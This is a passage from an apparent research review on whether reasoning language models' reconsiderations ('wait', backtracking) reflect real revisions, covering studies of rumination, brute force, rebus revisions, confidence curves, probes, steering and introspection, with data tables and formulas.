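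Other tests fit this arithmetic. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science questions, prompted revision improved 233 answers and worsened 342 across five models that were not running in a reasoning mode. Scores fell by 2.6 points on easy questions but only 1.1 on hard ones, where the models had fewer correct answers to lose. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) sampled several answers to each question before asking the model to reflect. On questions of medium difficulty, reflection helped when most or all of the sampled answers were wrong, and often did harm when at least half were right.

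A model can also revise too readily on tasks with no clear standard of correctness. In Stav and colleagues' version of the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Since it replaced almost every clue, it was not using the second look to judge whether the first clue was good.

### Adding "Wait" to the trace

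A reasoning model's "wait" appears partway through its own trace, without a user's prompt to revise. Muennighoff and colleagues came closer to this with a 32-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning traces. Whenever the model produced the signal to stop thinking, the software replaced it with "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", but after the added "Wait" it reread the question, went through the letters again and found three.

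They also ran the control missing from the forced second pass, a condition in which the software blocked the stop signal twice but added no word.

| | AIME 2024 (30 problems) | MATH-500 (500) | GPQA Diamond (198) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops when it wants to | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Continues twice, no word added | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| Continues twice, "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
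| Continues twice, "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

AIME is a maths competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond consists of PhD-level science questions. Adding "Wait" raised scores by 2.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.5 on GPQA compared with making the model continue without an added word, so the word has an effect beyond that of extra length. Compared with letting the model stop, adding "Wait" produced no gain on MATH-500, four more correct answers on GPQA and one more on AIME. "Hmm" did just as well as "Wait" on two of the three tests.

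Adding "Wait" repeatedly produced the paper's best-known result, a rise from 50% to 57% on AIME, or two more correct answers out of 30. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that further repetitions had inconsistent effects. Performance rose when the software added the fourth "Wait" and fell when it added the fifth.

These additions come at the end of a trace, when the model already has an answer. Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, intervened midway, so their experiment comes closest to a fair test of benefit. While Qwen3-8B worked on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, they monitored a confidence score calculated from its next-token probabilities. When the score fell below a threshold, the software either made the model rewrite its last sentence and carry on, or told it to review its reasoning, find any error and continue from there.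 Of the interrupted traces, 35.4% reached the correct answer after a rewrite, compared with 65.8% after a review.

Both interventions began at the same kind of low point, so the difference can't be due to one group of traces being in more trouble. But the reviews used more tokens, and the test covered only one model and 30 problems. The software also chose when to intervene and told the model what to do, so the result shows that Qwen3-8B can benefit from reconsidering when prompted at a low point. Its unprompted reconsiderations may be less effective. In the trace that Zeng and colleagues print, the model had already written "Wait" twice and was repeating the same reasoning when the software intervened.

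## Do models get stuck and then see the problem differently?

A model can't pause to think, so if it reaches an impasse, its reasoning trace should show it repeatedly returning to one idea or writing at length without producing a new candidate answer.

R1 often repeats itself. Marjanović and colleagues had GPT-4o divide 400 of its traces into stages and checked the labels by hand. R1 usually states the goal, works out a first answer, and then reconsiders that answer in a series of cycles. In some cycles it tries a new approach, which it either finishes or drops partway. In many of the shorter cycles it goes back over an approach it has already examined, and Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination.

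In one trace, R1 has to count the ways to seat eight people around a table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas sit together and rotations don't count as different. It first treats the trio as a single block. The block and the five other people can sit in 5! = 120 ways, and the trio can swap places in 3! = 6 ways, which gives the correct answer, 720. R1 then fixes Pierre's seat, puts Rosa and Thomas on either side of him, and gets 240. This assumes that Pierre sits in the middle of the trio, but he could also sit at either end, and each of the three positions gives 240. In the passages that Marjanović and colleagues print, R1 never checks this assumption. It gets 240 again in the thirteenth cycle, and in the twentieth it fixes Pierre's seat once more and gets 480.

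The unexamined assumption and the repetition both resemble a human impasse. But R1 had found the correct answer at the start. Its problem was that it had several conflicting answers and no reliable way to choose between them, whereas a person at an impasse has run out of things to try.

Marjanović and colleagues also measured rumination by the share of five-word sequences that a trace repeats. This share rose with the difficulty of the maths problem, as one would expect if R1 were getting stuck. But harder problems also tend to produce longer traces, and longer texts repeat more sequences anyway. Not all reasoning models ruminate. Alibaba's Qwen3 goes through cycles much like R1's, but the traces of gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, are far shorter and lack these cycles.

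### Brute force in place of insight

Models can also avoid an impasse by trying far more possibilities than a person could. In *Creativity or Brute Force?*, Han, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this with 242 maths and 236 logic puzzles from a puzzle website. In one puzzle, Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, up to a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue the same sum, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount.

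OpenAI's o3 worked out that the two amounts are in the ratio 5 to 7, then checked all the possible values until it found $384,615 for Sandy and $538,461 for Sue. When the prompt told it to avoid brute force, o3 expressed the digit move in algebra. If Sue's amount has *n* digits, of which *d* is the first and *R* is the number formed by the rest, then

Sue = *d* × 10ⁿ⁻¹ + *R*  and  Sandy = 10*R* + *d*

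With the ratio of 5 to 7, this gives *R* = *d* × (5 × 10ⁿ⁻¹ − 7) / 65, which leaves only a few cases to check. By treating the amount as a sum instead of a row of digits, o3 changed how it represents the problem, but it did so because of an instruction rather than a failed attempt.

The table shows how often a model used brute force on a puzzle whose published human solution did not. The second figure in each pair comes from a prompt that discouraged brute force and included a hint.

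| Model | Maths puzzles | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 9.5% → 3.7% | 15.9% → 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.0% → 8.0% | 13.7% → 8.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 31.2% → 25.2% | 32.4% → 26.0% |

Progress monitoring theory would predict some of this, because a model that can test thousands of values always has a promising move. So a model that uses brute force may still be capable of the insight.

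Sometimes, though, models do seem unable to find the insight. They used brute force more often on puzzles whose human solution they could not summarise properly. They also did worst on puzzles that require finding a hidden pattern, although people rated these about as difficult as the others. One asks for a five-letter word in which twice the fifth letter is the first, a twentieth of the first is the third, and a fifth of the third is the second or fourth. The solver has to read the letters as Roman numerals to get the answer, CIVIL.

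Han and colleagues used o3 to judge which solutions, including its own, relied on brute force. Since OpenAI keeps o3's traces private, the judge was given only o3's finished solutions, which may leave out false starts.

### How often do traces contain restructuring?

Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, looked for restructuring on a much larger scale. They had GPT-4.1 label 28 elements of reasoning in 192,212 traces from 18 models and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. The elements include restructuring, which they define as reformulating a problem for new insight, and backtracking, which means revisiting and correcting earlier steps. GPT-4.1 scored each element 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

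The people and 15 of the models worked on the same 30 problems. These are their average scores, adjusted for length:

| Element | People, correct | People, incorrect | Models, correct | Models, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Backtracking | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Models scored higher than people on restructuring, but this doesn't mean they had more insights. The definition of restructuring doesn't require an earlier reading of the problem to have failed, so a reformulation at the start could count. People thinking aloud also leave familiar steps unsaid, as Li and colleagues point out, and this lowers their scores.

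On these 30 problems, models backtracked more in correct traces than in incorrect ones. But in the larger collection, backtracking was linked to failure on algorithmic problems, with a score of −0.17 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no link. The results may differ because the 30 shared problems included everyday dilemmas, such as a friend who is slow to answer texts. As with strategy shifts, neither result shows whether backtracking itself affects accuracy.

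Li and colleagues also found that models most often begin by deriving new facts from known ones, before they have described the problem. This was the opening in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on diagnosis problems. Successful traces tended to begin by picking out the relevant features. When a model skips that step, an observer has less evidence for judging whether its reading of the problem changed later.

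### Separating a revision from a phrase

A stricter method is to compare the solution before and after each reconsideration, as *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) did for eleven models on 400 rebus puzzles, 300 in Chinese and 100 in English. A rebus represents a word or phrase through pictures, sounds and the arrangement of letters, and psychologists use rebuses as insight problems. In a pilot, models also made more substantive revisions on rebuses than on maths problems, with 63 in 120 rebus traces, compared with 38 in 119 traces on AIME 2024 and 3 in 120 on MATH-500.

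They divided each trace into steps and recorded three things after every step:

- **Candidate answers**, including which one the model currently prefers.
- **Evidence**, meaning the clues the model has used and how it interprets them.
- **Verification**, meaning whether the evidence supports the candidate, conflicts with it or leaves the matter open.

A passage counts as a possible Aha moment if it has an outward sign of reconsideration, such as a reflective phrase, a conflict or a new candidate. To count as substantive, it must also have an earlier state to revise (*p*), an identifiable trigger (*t*), a change in the core of that state (*u*) and explicit grounds in the evidence (*g*). Each condition is worth 1 if met and 0 if not, and so is the outward sign, *C*:

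*S* = *C* × *p* × *t* × *u* × *g*

One missing condition therefore makes the whole product 0. Guo and colleagues also rate the quality of the state before and after the revision, as the average of three scores:

*Q* = (*q*_A + *q*_E + *q*_V) / 3

The answer score, *q*_A, is 1 if the preferred answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The evidence score, *q*_E, runs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the verification score, *q*_V, can be 0, 0.5 or 1.

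One English puzzle shows a large letter E with the letters M and A inside it. Gemini 3.5 Flash reads this as "M and A in E" and first links the sound to "man-in-the-moon". Then it writes, "No, let us sound it out carefully", and gets "M, A, in, E", which it reads as Maine. The position of the letters now supplies the "in" of the answer. The model later writes "Let us reconsider" but only repeats the same answer and explanation.

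| Point in the trace | Preferred answer | *q*_A | *q*_E | *q*_V | *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "No, let us sound it out" | "man-in-the-moon" or similar | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| After it | Maine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After "Let us reconsider" | Maine | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"No, let us sound it out carefully" begins a substantive revision that raises *Q* by 0.67, whereas nothing in the state changes after "Let us reconsider."

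Most reconsiderations were like the second phrase. The published counts for the eleven models add up to 19,165 possible Aha moments and 6,386 substantive revisions. Those revisions had five kinds of outcome:

| What the model did | Number of revisions |
|---|---|
| Found a better state and kept it | 2,413 |
| Found a better state but did not keep it | 1,435 |
| Found no better state and kept none of the changes | 1,073 |
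| Kept a change that made the state no better | 1,119 |
| Kept a change that made the state worse | 346 |

About one reconsideration in eight led to a lasting improvement. The models with the longest traces dominate these totals. The share of reconsiderations that were substantive ranged from 14.7% for Kimi K2.6 to 67.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A revision can be substantive without involving restructuring. The scheme doesn't require the first reading to have ruled out the later one, so a model can qualify by noticing a detail it had overlooked and changing its guess. The scheme also doesn't test whether a revision carries over to new puzzles, because the models worked on each puzzle separately.

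Guo and colleagues relied heavily on language models to label the traces. Two of the models under test, Qwen 3.8 Max and GPT-5.5, labelled the same 50 traces and agreed 89.7% of the time on whether a substantive revision had occurred. In another sample of 110 traces, people had confirmed 62 revisions as effective. A search for reflective wording caught 48 of these but also flagged 37 passages wrongly, while the full scheme caught 49 and flagged only 11 wrongly. Searching for reflective wording therefore finds most effective revisions, but the wording alone is weak evidence that a revision was effective.

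The results for three proprietary models rest on very little text. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of 105 characters of working per puzzle, GPT-5.5 wrote 154 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 310, compared with 19,205 for Kimi K3. Guo and colleagues ran the three proprietary models with reasoning mode off, so the working is what the prompt asked for, not a normal reasoning trace. The results therefore provide little evidence about how these models reconsider when they reason at length.

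### Finding a better reading and leaving it

The share of better states that models found and then lost ranged from 7.7% for GPT-5.5 (3 of only 39) to 60.2% for Doubao 2.1 Pro (653 of 1,084).

Models also often noticed a problem without fixing it. Among traces in which a model wrote that a clue conflicted with its answer, the share with no effective revision afterward ranged from 32.7% for Qwen 3.8 Max to 66.9% for MiniMax M3. By the four tests for a genuine self-correction moment, these traces often have signal without benefit.

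Final answers were still more accurate than initial ones in every model, by 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points. Guo and colleagues could make this comparison only for traces in which the model settled on an answer and then kept checking it. The largest gain, for GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from just 44 puzzles, where five wrong answers became right and no right answers became wrong. For five of the eleven models, the 95% interval for the gain includes zero. Across all the models, 115 of 1,560 wrong initial answers became right and 33 of 744 right ones became wrong. In 103 of the 115 corrections, the trace also contained an effective revision that replaced a wrong answer with the right one, so most of the corrections had a visible reason.

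Models also abandon correct answers to riddles. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 models released between 2023 and 2025 on 201 Japanese children's riddles. The riddles depend on puns, readings of numbers, hidden instructions or taking a written character apart, which resembles chunk decomposition. On the 120 riddles that people also attempted, the human average was 52.9%. Reasoning models averaged 17.6% and other models 7.6%. GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored within the margin of error of the human average.

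Mizumoto and colleagues checked four models with usable traces for "verification failure", their term for cases where the correct answer appears in the trace but the model gives a different one.

| Model | Wrong answers | Correct answer appeared in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 172 | 9 (5%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140 | 35 (25%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 157 | 48 (31%) |
| Grok 4 | 122 | 48 (39%) |

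Mizumoto and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds because their search misses correct answers that are worded differently. But the search also counts any appearance of the right word, even if the model never proposed it as the answer. A model that lists dozens of guesses will sometimes include the right one by luck, so the true rates could be higher or lower than those reported.

Han and colleagues also found that models often fail to defend a correct solution. They took 14 difficult puzzles that o3 had got wrong and told models to use o3's flawed solution to correct the human one, which was right. More than 60% of the time, the models accepted that the human solution was wrong, though they may have been deferring to the prompt more than judging the solution.

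Models fail some rebuses because they don't recognize what is in the picture, before they have to choose between interpretations. When Guo and colleagues gave three models a description of what each picture contained, accuracy rose by 10 to 16 points. A further hint about how to interpret the clues changed accuracy by only +5, +1 and −2 points. If the main obstacle had been finding a new way to read the puzzle, the hint should have helped more than the description.

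### How far does this resemble human fixation?

Psychologists call it fixation when a solver persists with a misleading idea, such as seeing the box in Duncker's candle problem only as a container. A model seems to do the same when it identifies a conflict but keeps its answer. However, the model may persist partly because of the text it has already written, which an experimenter can delete.

Guo and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max. They stopped each trace at the first conflict that followed a preferred answer. The model then continued with either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a standard summary of the evidence and the conflict.

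| Outcome | Qwen 3.7 Plus, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.7 Plus, removed | Qwen 3.8 Max, reasoning kept | Qwen 3.8 Max, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer retained | 34 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 21 of 44 | 4 of 44 |
| Wrong answer corrected | 6 of 60 | 11 of 60 | 5 of 44 | 7 of 44 |
| Right answer lost | 1 of 22 | 4 of 22 | 4 of 31 | 9 of 31 |

Both models gave up wrong answers much more readily without their earlier reasoning, but they rarely replaced them with right ones. Removing the reasoning led to seven more corrections across the two models, an increase that could be due to chance, and to eight more lost answers. Human solvers have a similar difficulty after a failed attempt.

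Sampling three separate continuations helped Qwen 3.7 Plus find more answers but not choose well among them. With the earlier reasoning removed, the three continuations included the correct answer for 16 of the 60 puzzles, compared with 8 when the reasoning was kept. The model then picked the correct answer for 10 of those 16 puzzles, compared with 7 of the 8.

This difficulty in choosing differs from fixation. A fixated person has not yet thought of the better reading, and can usually see that it fits once it comes to mind. Mizumoto and colleagues report that people relatively rarely produce the correct answer and then fail to endorse it. Models often write down the better reading and then abandon it. Constraint relaxation explains how a solver finds a new reading, but not why a solver would abandon one that fits.

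Keeping the old answer is also not the main problem for most of the models. In eight of the eleven, the model kept its earlier answer in fewer than half of the traces that had a conflict but no effective revision. In the rest of those traces, the model had changed its answer without an effective revision or had not settled on an answer before the conflict.

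## Does the model's confidence shift when it reconsiders?

Nobody seems to have published a study that collects warmth ratings from reasoning models at regular intervals, as Metcalfe and Wiebe did with people, so the evidence about models comes from substitute measures. Partway through a trace, a researcher can ask the model to rate its confidence, use forced answering to see how much probability it puts on an answer, or use a probe to predict the answer it will give.

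*Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) defines a confidence curve of this kind. If a trace ends in the answer *A*, the confidence after step *i* is

*c*ᵢ = P(*A* | the problem and the first *i* steps)

The curve runs from *c*₀, before any reasoning, to the value after the last step.

Forced answering is a narrower measure than warmth. Someone halfway through an algebra problem may rightly feel warm but could only guess if made to answer at once. Forced answering can therefore give a flat line and a late jump even on a routine problem, where people's warmth rises gradually.

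A measure of progress would be closer to warmth. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained small reasoning models to estimate their progress from 0 to 100% as they worked. On maths problems, the best model was off by 16 percentage points on average. But the training defined progress as the share of the trace already written, so a model that has written three-quarters of its trace should report 75% even if its attempt is bound to fail.

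### How to read a confidence curve

Suppose a model works on a question with four options, and a researcher takes five evenly spaced readings of the probability of its eventual answer. Pure guessing would give 0.25. The share of the rise that falls in the last interval is

share = (*c*₅ − *c*₄) / (*c*₅ − *c*₁)

| Invented curve | Readings | Total rise | Share in the last interval |
|---|---|---|---|
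| Late jump | 0.26, 0.28, 0.30, 0.33, 0.90 | 0.64 | 89% |
| Steady climb | 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.60 | 25% |
| Flat | 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88, 0.88 | 0 | None to divide |

The flat curve suggests that the model had settled on its answer before it wrote any reasoning. If such a trace includes a "wait", the model's favoured answer did not visibly change there.

One high confidence reading at the start of a trace is not enough to show that a model has settled on its answer. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that models could often give the right answer to an arithmetic problem straight away, but became less able to do so partway through their reasoning. They usually did not settle on the correct answer until near the end of the trace.

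Averaging confidence across traces can also make sudden jumps look like a steady climb. If four traces each jump from 0.25 to 0.90, but in different intervals, their average goes 0.25, 0.41, 0.58, 0.74, 0.90.

### Recall questions and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tracked DeepSeek-R1 and the 120-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-OSS on two multiple-choice tests. Most questions in MMLU-Redux, which covers 57 subjects, test recall, while those in GPQA-Diamond usually take several steps of reasoning.

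A probe that read the activations at a single token predicted R1's final MMLU answer only 32% of the time, barely better than chance. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token written so far, reached 88% when averaged over all positions in the trace. An attention probe trained on randomly assigned answers reached only 28%, so the probes trained on R1's actual answers were extracting information from its activations rather than solving the questions themselves.

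The team compared the probes with forced answering and with a reader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text and asked to identify the option the model was leaning towards or report that it couldn't tell. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the reader was. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and generally improved together.

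Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace. A difference near 0 means the text revealed the answer at about the same pace as the activations. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text and activations were less well matched on the hard questions than R1's. These are averages over many questions, so the gradual improvement on GPQA-Diamond could still consist of sudden jumps at different points in individual traces.

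Difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller models trained on R1's traces, the probe could generally decode the answer to an MMLU question only later in the trace. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half. A small model may therefore need reasoning that is superfluous for R1.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tested whether models use the information about the answer in their activations by removing the direction that corresponds to it. In a 32-billion-parameter model from the R1 family, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one task. The effect was smaller in other models and tasks, but it suggests that this information can causally affect a model's answer.

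### More reconsideration in doubtful traces

Boppana and colleagues found that models reconsider about half as often in high-confidence traces. They counted a trace as high-confidence only if the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% at every step. On MMLU, 215 of R1's 522 traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514 qualified. Gemini labelled the steps in which the model reconsidered, had a sudden realization or backtracked.

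| Passages per step, MMLU | R1, high-confidence | R1, other | GPT-OSS, high-confidence | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realization | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtracking | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The link holds in both models and for every type of passage. But the abstract's claim that these passages appear "almost exclusively" in traces with large shifts in belief is too strong. Even in traces where the probe's reading stayed steady, GPT-OSS wrote one about every 19 steps and R1 one every 50. Some of these passages may be habit, and others may express doubt that the probe can't detect, since a model can be sure of option B but unsure of a date it mentioned while reasoning.

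Difficulty could again explain the link, since harder questions may both lower the probe's confidence and prompt more reconsideration. In that case, a reader could infer from the wording that the question is probably hard, but could infer little about the moment at which the wording appears.

### No consistent link from step to step

If a self-correction moment reflects a change of mind, the probe's output should change at about the same time. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of at least 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next. They checked whether reconsiderations were more common in the ten steps after a shift than in ten-step stretches without one.

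On MMLU, R1 reconsidered about twice as often after a shift in confidence, and GPT-OSS reconsidered in 59% of the windows after a shift, compared with 35% of other windows. On GPQA-Diamond, R1 showed no such link, and GPT-OSS was less likely to reconsider after a shift.

Whether reconsiderations came before or after shifts in confidence also varied. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow shifts, with little sign that they led to further ones. GPT-OSS's reconsiderations seemed to come before shifts on both tests, as if writing the doubt helped to change the answer. Other choices of window length and threshold gave substantially different results.

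Part of the inconsistency may come from the method. At GPT-OSS's overall rate of 0.064 reconsiderations per step on MMLU, about half of all ten-step windows would contain one even if they occurred at random, so shifts and reconsiderations would often coincide by chance. The team also trained its probes on MMLU and applied them unchanged to GPQA-Diamond. There, the GPT-OSS probe predicted the final answer only 51% of the time, averaged over positions, and was overconfident. Some of the apparent shifts may be the probe's own errors, so the reversal is weak evidence against GPT-OSS in particular.

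### One large jump and a long tail

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three smaller open models, including the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning on maths, logic and GPQA-Diamond problems. They call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS, that rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The ratio would be 1 for the steady climb described above and 19 for the late jump.

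Google's Gemma 4 typically reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of the trace, depending on the test, and GPT-OSS after 43 to 68%. After that point, the models often hedged and rechecked, but the probability of the final answer hardly changed.

Before the boundary, however, GPT-OSS's confidence did shift in a good proportion of its maths traces. At some point it assigned a fairly high probability to another answer, 0.69 on average, and later abandoned that answer. These traces were more than twice as long as those that went directly to the final answer. So whether confidence shifts depends heavily on when the model reconsiders, and the same "wait" may accompany a real revision early in a trace but no measurable change later.

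Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model family than on task difficulty, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasised difficulty. The two findings may be compatible, because Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the model could not answer correctly without reasoning and its confidence rose by at least 0.5 over the trace. These filters exclude flat confidence curves, which Boppana and colleagues found mostly on easy questions.

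A jump in confidence isn't evidence of insight either, because on a maths problem it may only mark the line where the calculation produced a result. To repeat Metcalfe and Wiebe's comparison, a researcher would need to test the model on both insight problems and routine problems, using a measure that can rise before the model has an answer. Forced answering also pushes a model to commit when it might have kept deliberating, as Scalena and colleagues acknowledge.

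Rising confidence also doesn't show that the answer is right. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model answered maths questions about images, and its confidence in its eventual answer grew at much the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. In Metcalfe's 1986 experiment, by contrast, people's ratings of warmth (how close they felt to a solution) rose more gradually before wrong answers than before right ones.

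### Asking the model for a rating

*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest equivalent to repeated warmth ratings from reasoning models. The study used three models with 32 billion parameters each. Each time a model reached an answer in its trace, the software added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and recorded the model's probabilities for the ten digits. The readings began only once the model had an answer, so they can't show whether it had any sense of being close to one before that.

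The models stated an answer 6 to 10 times per trace on average, but 84 to 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer. More than half the time, the word after a non-final answer was "wait", "but" or something similar. Ratings were slightly higher when the model was about to stop. Within a trace, the correlation between rating and stopping was 0.22. The highest possible value was 0.57, because so few of the answers were final. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.13.

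Steering gave a more striking result. Cheng and colleagues computed a "confidence direction" by subtracting the average activations behind low ratings from those behind high ratings. Adding this direction just after an answer lowered the probability of a word like "wait" by 22 to 34 percentage points, and subtracting it raised the probability by 36 to 42 points. In one competition problem, the unsteered model reached 107 and immediately raised the possibility of a smaller answer. With the direction added, it wrote "So I'll go with 107" and stopped.

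This links reconsideration to something inside the model that also governs its ratings. A different direction, which the team fitted to the act of stopping, changed the use of words like "wait" but had little effect on ratings, so the link can't merely reflect control over those words. Still, steering shows what the direction can do when researchers manipulate it, and Cheng and colleagues caution that models may not use it to the same extent on their own. They also noticed traces that ended in resignation, with the model choosing an answer because it had already spent so long on the problem.

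In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's confidence changes when it hesitates. They studied two small models that reason about images, one of which had extra training to make its confidence ratings more accurate. They took a confidence rating just before each "wait" or "let me recheck" and another after the sentence that followed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two ratings differed by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of cases for the standard model and 49.0% for the model with extra training, and neither model's ratings fell systematically.

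The ratings always concerned the answer the model eventually gave, so this is weaker evidence that the hesitations are stylistic than it looks. If a "wait" led the model to reject some other answer, its confidence in the eventual one should have risen or stayed the same. A second result can be explained away less easily. When Yang and colleagues hid the entire trace, the model's rating was higher than when they hid three-quarters of it. The models seem to have based much of their confidence on something other than their reasoning.

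*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that predicts future events. The model stated essentially the same confidence with or without reasoning, even though its immediate answer differed from its usual one on a third of the test questions.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) came closest to Metcalfe's method of repeated reports, but with ordinary language models. Four models solved maths problems and, after every step, wrote how confident they were that everything so far was correct. At the step with their first error, the average rating was still between 95.1% and 99.9%. The rating fell by 10 points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama 3.1 and in fewer than 2% for the other three models.

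Theron then replaced the models' own confidence ratings at the error. A rating of 10% led to more corrections than one of 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. Placing the same low rating after a correct step made models abandon good work and lowered their success rate by up to 22.8 points. So written doubt can influence what a model does next, even if the model rarely expresses doubt at the right time.

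In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how well several stand-ins could spot answers that a small model had reached by a shortcut. In one condition, the prompt attributed the correct answer to a Stanford professor. Traces that depended on a shortcut tended to show high confidence from the start, much like the flat curve above.

They scored each measure by how often it ranked a shortcut trace above an honest one, so 0.5 is chance. Agreement among several forced answers sampled at each point scored between 0.70 and 0.94 across three maths conditions. The model's own numerical ratings scored 0.76 with the professor's hint, but 0.41 and 0.48 in the other two conditions.

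### Would a better rating be introspection?

A model can give an accurate confidence rating without drawing on its internal state. If it has learned that answers to geometry questions are often wrong, it can give a low rating based on the question alone. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues) therefore sets a stricter standard. A process counts as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of compute or less. In the paper's experiments, models that reasoned about their own temperature setting could appear to introspect while failing this standard. To meet it, a confidence rating would have to be more reliable than an estimate from, say, an equally large model that reads the question and the trace.

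Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, agree that privileged access is necessary for introspection but deny that it is sufficient. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule could be highly accurate without representing the model's own state *as* a state, which they think introspection in the strong sense requires.

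Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that had seemed to show introspection. In one, Llama models learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. When Singh's team broke the link between the labels and the meaning of the text, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the most common label.

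The other was an experiment by Lindsey, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Lindsey added an activation pattern associated with writing in capital letters, and in some trials the model reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept". Singh and colleagues added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. In these trials too, four open models often claimed that someone had tampered with their activations. They may have detected something unusual without being able to tell where it came from. However, Singh and colleagues could not run these trials on the Claude model that Lindsey used.

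Other researchers have replied with evidence from inside the models. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed activations without changing the visible text, and the model had to report whether and where this had happened. The study found internal components that affected both reports. Identifying the location takes more than a vague sense that something is odd, and the study concludes that the model processes information about its internal state before it answers. But noticing an artificial change to activations is a different task from noticing ordinary doubt about a sum.

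*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) separates what a model can report from what its activations contain. The researchers altered one part of a model's computation and asked the model what had changed, using a copy given only the visible output as a baseline. At the point where the model writes its answer, its activations distinguished real alterations from sham ones with no errors on new cases, so missing information would not explain a wrong report there.

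Cheng and colleagues' results suggest the same about confidence. The team measured how far the activations at each answer pointed along the confidence direction. In wrong traces, the model's stated confidence rating had almost no correlation with whether it was about to stop (0.09 for Olmo 3 and −0.03 for Qwen 3), while the activations had correlations of 0.36 and 0.58. The third model, which had learned from R1's traces without reinforcement learning of its own, showed no such correlation across all its traces. For at least two of the models, then, the activations predicted whether the model would reconsider better than its stated rating did.

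## Does the model detect an error before it writes a correction?

When a model writes "Wait, half of 2 is 1", it may have detected the error before writing "wait" or only while writing the words that follow. The text looks the same either way. In Kou and colleagues' tests with planted errors, models wrote "wait" more often after errors than after correct steps, so in some cases the model must have detected the error before writing the word. Other researchers have looked for signs of this detection in models' activations.

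### What an error probe picks up

The probes in the previous section predicted which answer a model would give. An error probe predicts whether the answer is wrong. To train one, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, had a model solve 100 competition maths problems. They labelled each trace 1 if its answer was wrong and 0 if it was right, recorded the activations *h* at the last token, and fitted weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

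p(error) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

came as close as possible to the labels. Here *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the results, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. They did this for several layers and kept the one that worked best.

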